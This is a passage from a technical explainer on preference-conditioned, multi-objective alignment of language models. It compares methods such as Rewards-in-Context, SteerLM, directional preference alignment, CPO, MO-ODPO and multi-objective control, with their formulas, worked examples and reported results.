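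The same reward models labelled the training data, filtered the new answers and scored the test answers. In a later re-run by Lee and colleagues, merged specialist models did better than Rewards-in-Context on assistant questions with about the same compute (18.53 GPU hours against 20.12). In the same re-run, Rewards-in-Context did far worse when scored with reward models not used in its training.

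With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour weighted equally, specialist models trained on one reward scored well on that reward and poorly on the others, while Rewards-in-Context had the most balanced scores. Across 13 mixes of weights, its trade-off front was also better than that of merged specialists. The method worked on language models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, generally better on the larger ones, and on an image generator with rewards for beauty and small file size.

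Yang and colleagues' GPU hours for the assistant task with two objectives were:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five mixes | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, offline stage only | 1 | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, one online round | 1 | 103.6 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 1 | 153.2 |

Most of the saving comes from avoiding reinforcement learning runs, which took around 300 hours each. An online round took 49.6 hours, nearly as much as the whole offline stage.

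Rewards-in-Context did badly when the two rewards rose together. Yang and colleagues tried a pair of very similar reward models (correlation 0.60) and a pair measuring the verbosity and complexity of summaries (correlation 0.35). Neither produced a clear front. They attribute this to the model learning the correlation and then attending mainly to one of the two numbers.

Some of this is expected, since two rewards that rise together have less of a trade-off between them. But a user who wants a helpful answer in few words is asking for a high score on helpfulness and a low score on length, two scores that usually rise together, and the training data contains few examples of that combination.

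Other researchers have kept using the test set-up. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) still uses the same two tasks, with the harmlessness, helpfulness and humour rewards.

### How SteerLM differs

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, had put several scores in the prompt four months before Rewards-in-Context. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Train an attribute prediction model on human ratings, so that it can rate a response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and toxicity.
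2. Use it to rate the responses in other datasets.
3. Fine-tune the language model to produce each response from the prompt and a string of its ratings, such as `helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0`.

*HelpSteer* (2023) applied this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with nine attributes and a 13-billion-parameter model to predict them.

The offline stage of Rewards-in-Context is nearly the same as SteerLM's, but the methods differ afterwards. At inference, SteerLM's developers append the best value of each attribute to get the most helpful answer, and the method has no mapping from a user's weights to a trade-off. Its online stage is also more limited. According to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the original SteerLM trains on existing datasets and then has one optional round of fine-tuning on new answers. Yang and colleagues add that SteerLM generates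 those answers from scores already in the data, whereas Rewards-in-Context uses scores near the Pareto front.

They also argue that SteerLM's whole-number ratings may make it harder for a model to extrapolate to scores higher than any it has seen. That may be right, but they did not include SteerLM as a baseline.

Neither Rewards-in-Context nor SteerLM checks during training that the model obeys a request. Each training example pairs an answer with its true scores, and the developers hope that the model will generalise to the scores they request later. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness in SteerLM and describes SteerLM 2.0, which is meant to correct it. Unlike Rewards-in-Context, SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses for a prompt and a set of requested ratings. It then trains the model to give more probability to responses that are likely to have those ratings, according to the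 attribute prediction model.

### Scores that no answer can reach

A model that learned to meet every achievable target could still have trouble with unachievable ones, which the p = infinity mapping regularly sets. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 3 answers in 100,000 reach 4.0 on a single objective, so 160,000 answers would include about five. If two objectives are unrelated, about one answer in a billion reaches 4.0 on both, but the mapping sets that target for every user who weights them equally.

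Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula divides by the probability that an answer to the prompt gets the requested scores. When no answer does, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The model's response is then hard to predict because it depends on what the model learned from other prompts.

In the wasp example, helpfulness scores range from 1 to 9 and harmlessness scores from 2 to 10, so equal weights lead to a request for 9 and 10. Answer A matches the requested helpfulness score, and the refusal matches the requested harmlessness score. Answer B matches neither but is the closest overall. The user would want Answer B, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it.

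In one of Yang and colleagues' printed examples, a user wants help getting a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the forged documents to obtain. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't know what a fake identity was. At equal weights, it gave ordinary advice on applying with real proof of identity, which is a reasonable compromise.

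In the other example, a user wants pranks to play with a pen. The answer generated with equal weights contained an apology for not understanding, a defence of one of the earlier suggestions and a goodbye. Two examples from a 7-billion-parameter model don't show how often this happens. The requests for target scores do work on average, since the test curves moved with the weights.

Targets can also be too low. In the wasp example, answer E exactly meets a request for helpfulness 5 and harmlessness 3, although B is better on both. The mapping can also set targets too low. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and a range from −4 to 4, it requests a harmlessness of −0.8, which is below the average of the training data. For a question about boiling an egg, the most helpful answer is also perfectly harmless, so a model that hit this target would give a more harmful answer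 without making it more helpful. A weighted sum never favors such an answer, because extra harmlessness always increases the sum.

Both problems arise because the mapping assumes that the score obtained is a fixed function of the score requested, separately for each objective and identically for every prompt. The limit with the exponent p is meant to represent the trade-off, but its shape is a guess and stays the same for the prompts about the egg and the fake identity. Yang and colleagues list context-dependent mappings as future work.

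In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the numbers depend on the prompt. They argue that users often can't tell which weights suit a question, and that methods like Rewards-in-Context waste computation by training on randomly chosen mixes that make no sense for the prompt. They train a small network to read the prompt and predict suitable weights. To create the training targets, every reward model scores the answer that people preferred in existing comparisons, and a softmax (a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares summing to one) converts the scores into weights. The weights then replace the target scores in the prompt. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on summarisation, question answering and mathematical reasoning.

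The predicted weights reflect what annotators liked for similar questions, so they are most useful as a default for people who haven't stated a preference. Putting weights in the prompt also removes the impossible score levels, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An answer scoring 2 on both objectives therefore gets the same 50/50 label as one scoring −2 on both, even though the first answer is better.

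## How does directional preference alignment use a direction instead of target scores?

In directional preference alignment, the user specifies a trade-off between objectives instead of target scores. Wang and colleagues published the method in February 2024 and tested it on helpfulness and verbosity. The system prompt states this trade-off as a direction, such as 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, and training teaches the model to write answers that score highest in that direction.

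### A direction works like an exchange rate

The reward model gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and another for verbosity. The user's direction v is a pair of numbers, and an answer's reward is

R = v · r = v1 × helpfulness + v2 × verbosity

The pair has length one by convention. Doubling both numbers would double every answer's reward but leave the order unchanged, so only their ratio matters. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), one extra point of verbosity cancels the reward from 0.75 points of helpfulness, because 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

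Suppose a user asks how a heat pump works, and the model could answer with an essay, two paragraphs or a single sentence. The table gives invented scores for the three answers and the reward each one gets under three preference directions.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward at (1, 0) | Reward at (0.96, −0.28) | Reward at (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Essay | 80 | 90 | **80.0** | 51.6 | 10.0 |
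| B. Two paragraphs | 70 | 50 | 70.0 | **53.2** | 26.0 |
| C. One sentence | 50 | 10 | 50.0 | 45.2 | **34.0** |

The essay scores highest when verbosity has no weight. It is 10 points more helpful than the two paragraphs but 40 points more verbose, so it scores higher than them only while the penalty for each point of verbosity is below 10/40 = 0.25 points of helpfulness. The direction (0.96, −0.28) sets the penalty at 0.28/0.96 ≈ 0.29, so the two paragraphs score highest. They are 20 points more helpful than the single sentence and 40 points more verbose, so the sentence scores highest once the penalty exceeds 20/40 = 0.5, as it does at (0.8, −0.6), where the penalty is 0.75.

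With two objectives, a single angle specifies the direction. The direction (1, 0) is 0°, (0.96, −0.28) is about −16° and (0.8, −0.6) is about −37°. The penalty on verbosity, relative to the weight on the other objective, is the absolute value of the angle's tangent. In this example, the essay scores highest from 0° to −14°, the paragraphs from −14° to −27°, and the sentence beyond −27°.

Suppose the user instead asks for target scores of 90 for helpfulness and 10 for verbosity. None of the three answers meets both targets. The sentence has the right verbosity but is 40 points short on helpfulness, while the essay is 10 points short on helpfulness and 80 points too verbose. As with the impossible targets in Rewards-in-Context, nothing in the training determines which answer the model should write. The direction (0.8, −0.6) represents a similar preference for a helpful, short answer, but it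 can rank whatever answers are available.

### A reward model with ten outputs

Most reward models learn from comparisons, but this one learns from ratings. Wang and colleagues added a layer with ten outputs to Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by regression, which means minimising the squared gap between the predicted and the actual ratings:

loss = average of ‖predicted ratings − actual ratings‖²

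Regression gives the scores a fixed scale, so "70 for helpfulness" has a meaning on its own, unlike a score learned from comparisons.

The ratings came from two datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers, which people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 rated for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. Each dataset supplies five of the ten outputs. The "helpfulness" in the user's direction averages the four UltraFeedback ratings other than overall quality, so it is based on GPT-4's judgments, while "verbosity" is the HelpSteer rating and is based on human judgments.

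Wang, the paper's first author, gives the scores for one answer in the released reward model's card. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the answer is a bare list of nine words that includes "stunning" twice. The four ratings that make up helpfulness are 55.6, 68.7, 59.6 and 46.5, which average 57.6, and the verbosity score is 35.9. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), the reward is 0.8 × 57.6 − 0.6 × 35.9, or about 24.5.

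The human annotators gave this list a verbosity of 2 out of 4, which converts to 50 on the reward model's scale, where each step on the human scale is worth 20 points. With the human rating, the reward would have been about 16. One example is weak evidence of average accuracy, but training for short answers relies on the verbosity output. None of the reward model's ten outputs measures harm. Wang and colleagues list this kind of gap among the method's limitations, because a reward model that fails to recognise harmful content can lead the trained model to produce it.

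Other researchers have reused the reward model, but its outputs are easy to mislabel. Its text template lists six qualities, with verbosity sixth, whereas Wang's list of the ten outputs puts verbosity fifth and UltraFeedback's overall quality sixth. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the sixth output as verbosity. If Wang's list is right, that paper's verbosity scores are actually UltraFeedback overall quality scores.

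### Training on the best of sixteen

Wang and colleagues trained the language model by rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a method that Meta also used for Llama 2. The model writes many answers, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the ones it picked. With directions added, one iteration goes like this:

1. For each prompt, the program draws five directions at random.
2. The current model writes 16 answers for each direction, with the direction in the system prompt.
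3. The reward model scores all the answers, and the program computes v · r for each one, using the direction the model had when it wrote that answer.
4. The program keeps the best of each 16 and discards the other 15.
5. The language model trains to write the kept answers from the prompt and the direction, with the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning.

Rewards-in-Context replaces the requested scores with the scores a new answer actually received, so almost any answer can become a correct training example. Directional preference alignment leaves the direction unchanged and adds an answer to the training data only if it beats 15 others written for the same question. Only the relative scores matter, so the best answers to a hard question are kept even if every answer scores badly. Rewards-in-Context would probably discard them because its filter applies one threshold to all questions.

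If the rewards for one question and direction follow a bell curve, the best of 16 answers scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. After fine-tuning, the model should write answers closer to that level without selection, and the next iteration selects from those. The reward model's mistakes also accumulate over iterations, because the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated fine-tuning may worsen such biases.

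The loop needs a model that already varies its answers on request. Wang and colleagues started from the supervised version of Zephyr-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, which had not been trained on directions. To get the first batch of answers, they therefore trained a SteerLM model on half of UltraFeedback and had it write 80 answers, with varied target scores, to each prompt in the other half. SteerLM has trouble with impossible targets, but this does little harm here because the answers only have to differ from one another, and the selection step removes the bad ones.

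Later iterations alternate between the two halves of the dataset, so the model never writes training answers to prompts it has just trained on. Each iteration restarts fine-tuning from the supervised model, but with better answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues keep original UltraFeedback answers as about 15% of the data in each iteration, because a model can lose other abilities when it trains only on answers that a reward model scores highly.

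The four iterations took about 60 GPU hours of training each, or 240 in total, in addition to the one-time compute for the reward model and the SteerLM model. If each half holds about 32,000 prompts and the program uses all of them, one iteration produces about 2.6 million answers and keeps 160,000.

Adding a third objective would require scores from the reward model, a new range of directions and another round of this training. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) objects that what the model learns for different directions doesn't add up in its parameters, so a developer can't train objectives separately and combine them later. Erdogan proposes a method that allows this, and scores the results with Wang and colleagues' reward model.

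### Why training stopped at 45 degrees

Wang and colleagues sampled the training directions uniformly between 0° and −45°, so the weights on helpfulness and verbosity ranged from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). They argue that positive weights on verbosity are unnecessary because the helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, and training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. They describe the −45° end as a balance that favours less verbosity, and give no further reason for stopping there.

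Depending on the direction, one extra point of verbosity cancels out between zero and one point of helpfulness. Training samples the direction's angle uniformly, so for half of the training directions it cancels out less than 0.41 points.

The range leaves out users at both ends. Someone who wants a ten-minute speech or a long bedtime story may want more words than the most helpful answer contains. Suppose the model could also write a padded essay on heat pumps that scores 78 for helpfulness and 98 for verbosity. This essay gets a higher reward than the original only at angles above +14°. At the other end, someone reading on a watch might want a three-word answer that scores 35 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. This answer gets a higher reward than the single sentence only when a point of verbosity lowers the reward by more than 1.9 times what a point of helpfulness adds, which happens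 at angles below about −62°.

The argument from correlation is reasonable for the first case, since few people complain that chatbots write too little, but it doesn't apply to the second. Perhaps very steep directions would mostly have taught the model to write almost nothing, since an empty answer is the least verbose.

RLHFlow, the group that released the trained model, passes the limit on to users. Its instructions use whole numbers up to 100 in place of decimals and give 71 as the lowest suggested weight on helpfulness, which is 100 times the cosine of 45°. Users choose an angle first and convert it, so −15° becomes

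`helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26`

The instructions require the two weights to be such that, when each is divided by 100 and squared, the results add up to one. That rule also allows positive weights on verbosity, so a user could follow it and still leave the trained range. Mao and colleagues left that range when they tested the released model with eight directions, all between +10° and +45°.

The sample answer in RLHFlow's instructions illustrates how mild a setting −15° is. Asked for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, the model wrote five paragraphs, nearly 1,300 characters, that also covered the play's sources and film adaptations. This summary is longer than the conventionally trained model's in the paper and about nine times as long as the directional model's at −37°. These are single answers to slightly different prompts, and the model's output varies between runs, but a user who penalized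 verbosity would probably have expected fewer than five paragraphs.

### Results on Mistral-7B

The main comparison was with the finished Zephyr-β, one of the strongest models of its size when it came out. Its developers had trained the same supervised model on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested the supervised model itself and a SteerLM model that they trained on UltraFeedback.

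The evaluation used 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and ten directions, and averaged the two scores for each direction. From the first iteration on, the directional model had a better Pareto front than all three baselines, so it could match them on one score and beat them on the other. Each later iteration improved the front further.

The paper describes the directions in this test as running from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), with a positive sign on verbosity, although training used a negative one. If that were correct, nine of the ten test directions would have been outside the trained range. The positive sign is most likely a slip, because the paper's diagram of the method has the same error. The diagram gives the verbosity weight as 0.6, but the rewards of 15 and 18 it shows for answers with scores of (57, 51) and (69, 62) require a weight of −0.6.

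The result has weaknesses besides the sign. The reward model that scored the test had also selected the new answers used to train the directional model. The DPO model had instead trained on GPT-4's preferences and offered no way to request brevity, and the SteerLM model had learned from the existing data.

The targets for SteerLM were also hard. For each of five verbosity levels, Wang and colleagues requested the highest helpfulness score that any answer in UltraFeedback had at that level. That pair of scores was probably unattainable for most prompts, so the test measures SteerLM where it is weakest. A comparison with more modest targets would have been useful, although SteerLM's own developers also request the best value of each attribute.

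The changes are also small on the annotators' 0–4 scale, where one step equals 20 points of verbosity. All the models' average scores fall between about 40 and 55, so moving the direction across its whole range changed average verbosity by less than one step. Users may still notice the difference, because an average over 2,000 prompts hides larger changes on single questions like the *Romeo and Juliet* summary.

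The directional model did less well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one it wrote itself. The directional model beat SteerLM but was roughly level with DPO, and all the models won between about 5% and 12% of their comparisons. Average answer length ranged from about 400 to 1,800 characters across models and settings.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences, so a model that closely fits one may score less well with the other. This is plausible, and it would mean that much of the large lead in the first test came from fitting the reward model's preferences. The benchmark is also a poor test of control, because the judge isn't given the user's direction. A short answer for a user who asked for brevity gets no credit for being short, and the paper notes that language-model judges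 tend to prefer longer answers (AlpacaEval 2.0 includes an adjustment for length). The benchmark does show that the model gained its adjustable trade-off without becoming noticeably worse than DPO, as rated by an outside judge.

### Is a direction always feasible?

In their table of methods, Wang and colleagues list a "feasibility guarantee" for directional preference alignment but not for SteerLM. The guarantee holds, but it is modest. For any direction, some possible answer has the highest reward, so the user can't request a combination of rewards that no answer achieves. The table also lists the guarantee for ordinary DPO and PPO training, which don't let the user choose a trade-off at all.

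The answer with the highest reward may not be the one the user wants. Suppose the model could also write a one-paragraph answer about heat pumps that scores 58 for helpfulness and 30 for verbosity. It would suit a user who accepts a verbosity of up to 40, since the two-paragraph answer is too long and the one-sentence answer is less helpful. But as with answer C in the wasp example, no direction gives it the highest reward, although a target of (58, 30) would describe it exactly.

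Wang and colleagues defend the weighted sum by arguing that trying all the combinations covers a significant part of the Pareto front. This argument is stronger for average scores than for single answers. If the model wrote the two paragraphs half the time and the sentence the other half, its average scores would be 60 and 30, slightly better than the single paragraph's. Averaging fills the gap in the front, but each user still gets an answer that is either too long or less helpful than it could have been.

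Weighted sums also can't express a strict priority. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this limitation but uses them because they are simple and easy to interpret. For example, a user might want the most helpful answer available and care about length only to break ties. The direction (1, 0) ignores length, and with any penalty on verbosity, a large enough saving in words can outweigh some loss of helpfulness.

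Equal changes in the angle also don't produce equal changes in the answer. In the heat pump example, going from −26° to −27° replaces two paragraphs with one sentence, and the remaining 18 degrees of the trained range change nothing. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that, in engineering design problems, the chosen compromise depends on how a formula spreads its settings over the front as well as on which points it can reach. A trained model blurs these jumps because it learns from many questions whose preferred answers switch at different angles, but the user still can't predict how much a few degrees will change the answer.

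A direction also doesn't fix the level of each score. Suppose the model could answer a question about tax in full, with scores of 90 and 60, or briefly, with scores of 40 and 20. Under the direction (0.8, −0.6), these answers get rewards of 36 and 20, so the longer one is preferred, although the same direction favored a single sentence for the heat pump. This is often what people want, since some questions need more words than others. But a target for verbosity would work better for someone who has to fit every answer into a text message.

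Finally, a best answer is guaranteed to exist, but the model may not write it. The model is trained only on the best of 16 attempts, as scored by the reward model, for directions within the 45-degree range. A direction outside that range still has a best answer, but the model was not trained on such directions.

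## How can a prompt-conditioned model learn from comparisons and online feedback?

Rewards-in-Context and directional preference alignment train the model only on answers that fit the numbers in the prompt. A comparison pairs such an answer with one that fits them less well. Since 2024, researchers have trained preference-conditioned models on these pairs, first from existing datasets and then from answers that the model writes during training.

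### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on a result about RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise a reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The best possible model then gives an answer y to the prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next steps. Solving the equation for r turns any model into a reward function, which scores an answer by how far the model has raised its probability above the reference. Z(x) is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we put this reward into the loss for reward models:

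loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The preferred answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. Developers can minimise this loss with ordinary supervised training, without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of RLHF with PPO.

The preference weights are part of the prompt x, so which of two answers is preferred can depend on them. In the wasp example, the bare instructions beat the refusal by 8.3 to 1.9 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.9, and the refusal wins by 8.2 to 3.4 when harmlessness has a weight of 0.8. This gives two training examples with the same question and answers but opposite labels, so a model that ignores the weights can't fit both.

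The loss uses only the order, though. At the second setting, answer C beats answer B by 7.2 to 7.0, and that pair counts as much as the refusal's large win. Near-ties like this one probably add noise, since a small error in a reward model would reverse them.

### Scores in the prompt, comparisons from a dataset

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B to follow scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The user puts a token such as `Helpfulness:5` before the question and can omit any objective.

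The first stage works like SteerLM's fine-tuning, with ratings mostly from GPT-4. The 114,000 examples include 60,000 ordinary conversations. Equal shares of the rated examples have one, two or three scores, so that the model learns to handle missing scores.

The second stage applies DPO to 120,000 pairs. The answers come from UltraFeedback and the team's own safety dataset. For each question, the program attaches a requested score and calculates one reward for each of the four answers:

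R = ω1·g1 + ω2·g2 + ω3·g3

- If the prompt sets a score c for the objective, g = −λ × |p − c|, where p is the answer's rating.
- If the prompt leaves the objective out, g = p.

The program rewards an answer for being close to a requested score and for scoring as high as possible on the other objectives. Guo and colleagues gave the objectives equal weights ω and set λ to 0.5.

Suppose one answer is rated 5 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, and a second is rated 2 and 4. Ignoring harmlessness and the common factor ω, the first answer wins by 10 to 6 when the prompt contains no scores. With `Helpfulness:2` in the prompt, the helpfulness rating is no longer added to the total. The first answer instead loses 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for exceeding the requested score by 3, so the second wins by 4 to 3.5. The model then learns to prefer an answer that is worse on both objectives because its helpfulness matches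 the requested score.

The table shows how this training affected a model's scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

| Training | Requested 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Supervised stage, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with requested scores | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

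Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control the model had learned in the first stage, presumably because it favours good answers regardless of the score requested in the prompt. DPO with requested scores restored the control and widened its range, but almost all of the extra range is at the bottom. At the top setting, the two DPO versions differ by only 0.09 points, so the user mainly gains the ability to get a worse answer. The steps between settings are also very uneven, with 3.2 points between settings 2 and 3 and 0.05 between settings 4 and 5.

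The paper's main claim is an average score of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness tests, against 6.71 for the best baseline trained on the same data, a version of DPO that trains on the objectives one after another. The 7.69 average uses a different setting for each test, with `Helpfulness:5` for helpfulness, `Honesty:5` for honesty and `Harmlessness:5` for a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Any single setting used on all three tests averages between 5.92 and 6.71. With `Harmlessness:5`, the MT-Bench score falls from 7.11 to 4.09. Changing the setting for each test is fair, since the baselines have no such controls, but the gain depends on someone choosing the right setting for each kind of question.

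### Weights in the prompt, comparisons from the model's own answers

Training of this kind needs a rating for every answer on every objective. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference datasets for different objectives are usually separate, and that collecting joint ratings is laborious. It also argues that DPO on a fixed dataset overfits quickly. The dataset's answers come from other models, so training adjusts the probability of texts the model would rarely write, while the model's own typical mistakes may never appear in a pair.

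Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), creates the pairs during training:

1. The program draws preference weights at random, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them ahead of the question, for example `Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2`.
2. The current model writes two answers.
3. One reward model per objective scores both answers. The reward models see the question without the weights.
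4. The program takes the weighted sum of each answer's scores and labels the higher one as preferred.
5. The model trains on the pair with the DPO loss.

Each reward model can learn from its own dataset, so no dataset needs ratings for every objective. This benefit doesn't require online training, since reward models can also score a fixed dataset, as they do in Rewards-in-Context. Online training does remove the mismatch between the answers in the data and the answers the model writes, because the model trains on its own fresh answers. But it relies completely on the reward models, which may overrate some answers, as in directional preference alignment.

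Gupta and colleagues tested this on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. One task was Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual consistency, which favours shorter summaries. They plotted the average rewards at eleven mixes of weights and compared the curve with four baselines, all trained with roughly equal computation:

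- merged specialists, trained with reinforcement learning;
- merged specialists, trained with online DPO;
- a prompt-conditioned model, trained with reinforcement learning on the same weights;
- Rewards-in-Context.

MO-ODPO had a better curve than every baseline except the specialists trained with online DPO. These specialists scored highest on each single objective and had the widest curve, but their mixtures were worse than MO-ODPO's. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' poor scores on the objective they had not trained for.

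Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was not used in training, also compared 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline, at weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. A method won a prompt if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines', and the margin was smallest against prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning. Much of its advantage over merged specialists therefore seems to come from putting the weights in the prompt and training on many mixes, and less from DPO.

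On the summarization task, the two prompt-based methods also improved differently. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context but responded only weakly to the weights. More training widened its range of trade-offs. Rewards-in-Context covered a wide range early and then stopped improving.

In one printed example, a user asks about getting a bank job under a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advised against the plan and listed its risks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning suggested a fake CV. Gupta and colleagues count the first answer as both helpful and harmless. It is sensible, but it gives a user who asked for 80% helpfulness very little of what they wanted. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

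### A constraint that ties scores to weights

As with the wasp answers, very different weights in a weighted sum can lead to the same result. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who has 200 steps, each spent fishing or gathering wood. Either activity succeeds half the time, so he ends up with about 100 items however he divides his day. If the weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood gives a weighted sum of 60, and a 60/40 division gives 52. Gathering only wood is the best plan for any weight on wood above 0.5. The agents the team trained on weighted sums often let one objective dominate in this way.

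Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), aims for 60 wood and 40 fish when the user enters 0.6 and 0.4. It uses PPO instead of comparisons and trains on the model's own answers, with the weights at the start of the prompt. Alongside the usual weighted sum, it adds a constraint:

average of ( R_k − w_k )² ≤ 0.1

R_k is the average rescaled reward on objective k, and w_k is its weight. At each update, a short formula sets how much the weighted sum and the constraint each influence the change to the model, so that neither gets worse where possible. This adds little computation, and a single graphics card was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

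Since the weights lie between 0 and 1, the rewards need a similar scale:

rescaled reward = (reward − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

An average answer therefore gets a 1. In the constraint, a weight of 1 sets the target at an average answer, a weight of 0.5 sets it one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 sets it two standard deviations below. The averages are running averages over the training answers. At equal weights, the constraint pulls both scores down while the weighted sum pulls both up, and the result depends on their balance.

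The constraint changes what a low weight means. In a weighted sum, a humour weight of 0 means the user doesn't care whether the answer is funny. Under the constraint, it means the user wants an unfunny answer, which is probably closer to what someone asking about tax wants. For harmlessness, though, a weight of 0 sets the target too low, the same problem as with Rewards-in-Context and the boiled egg.

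The main test used Llama-2 7B and measured hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that a method's results dominate.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective control | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Multi-objective RLHF, five mixes | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Merged specialists | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The lead is large for humour and about 10% for harmlessness. He and colleagues also measured whether the answers' scores follow the order of the weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is perfect. MOC and multi-objective RLHF both scored 1.00 on both pairs, and the merged specialists averaged 0.98, so this measure barely separates these three methods. Rewards-in-Context scored lower, at 0.78 and 0.91. With three objectives the order was less reliable, and the correlation averaged 0.66 for MOC and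 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

The team then removed each part of the objective in turn, on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and constraint | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Constraint only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

This is the best evidence for the constraint, since everything else stayed the same. All three cases had the weights in the prompt, and the model followed them much less closely without the constraint.

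For weights it had not trained on, MOC kept the order perfectly in all eight tests and had a higher hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context each time. This was an easy test of generalisation because training covered every mix in steps of 0.1, including both extremes, so no new weight was more than 0.05 from a trained one. He and colleagues accurately call this interpolation.

All these scores come from reward models, and a high reward doesn't guarantee good text. When asked about getting close to a crocodile, the model set to full humour recommended a really big hat. With equal weights, it suggested enchantments and leather armour, and ended its answer with a word that doesn't exist.

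### Making the answer reveal the weights

In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) reported that MO-ODPO's answers had widely varying rewards under the same weights, and that the rewards for different weights overlapped heavily. A user who changed a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 could easily get an answer that the old setting might have produced.

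This happens because of how the pairs are produced. Training on the wasp pair with opposite labels would force a model to use the numbers, but online training generates two new answers each time and labels them only for the weights that produced them. The loss teaches the model which answer is better at that setting but never directly compares settings.

Xie and colleagues add a term based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. For a question X, an answer Y and weights W, it is

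I(Y; W | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | Y, X)

H stands for uncertainty. The formula takes the uncertainty about the weights before reading the answer and subtracts what remains afterwards. Suppose the weights are either 0.8/0.2 or 0.2/0.8 with equal chances, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the model writes the same answer for both, we learn nothing about the weights from reading it, so the mutual information is zero. If the answer always reveals which weights were used, the mutual information is one bit.

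Nobody can calculate this exactly for a language model, so the team uses an approximation that looks like DPO with the roles exchanged. The program takes an answer y written under weights w⁺, draws a second set of weights w⁻ at random, and computes

extra loss = −log σ( β_w log[ π(y | x, w⁺) / π_ref(y | x, w⁺) ] − β_w log[ π(y | x, w⁻) / π_ref(y | x, w⁻) ] )

Unlike DPO, which compares two answers under one prompt, this term compares the same answer under two prompts, and it needs no reward model. The team stops the first half of the term from updating the model, to avoid overfitting to the model's own answers, so training only makes the answer less likely under the wrong preference weights. The full method is called MI-EPO.

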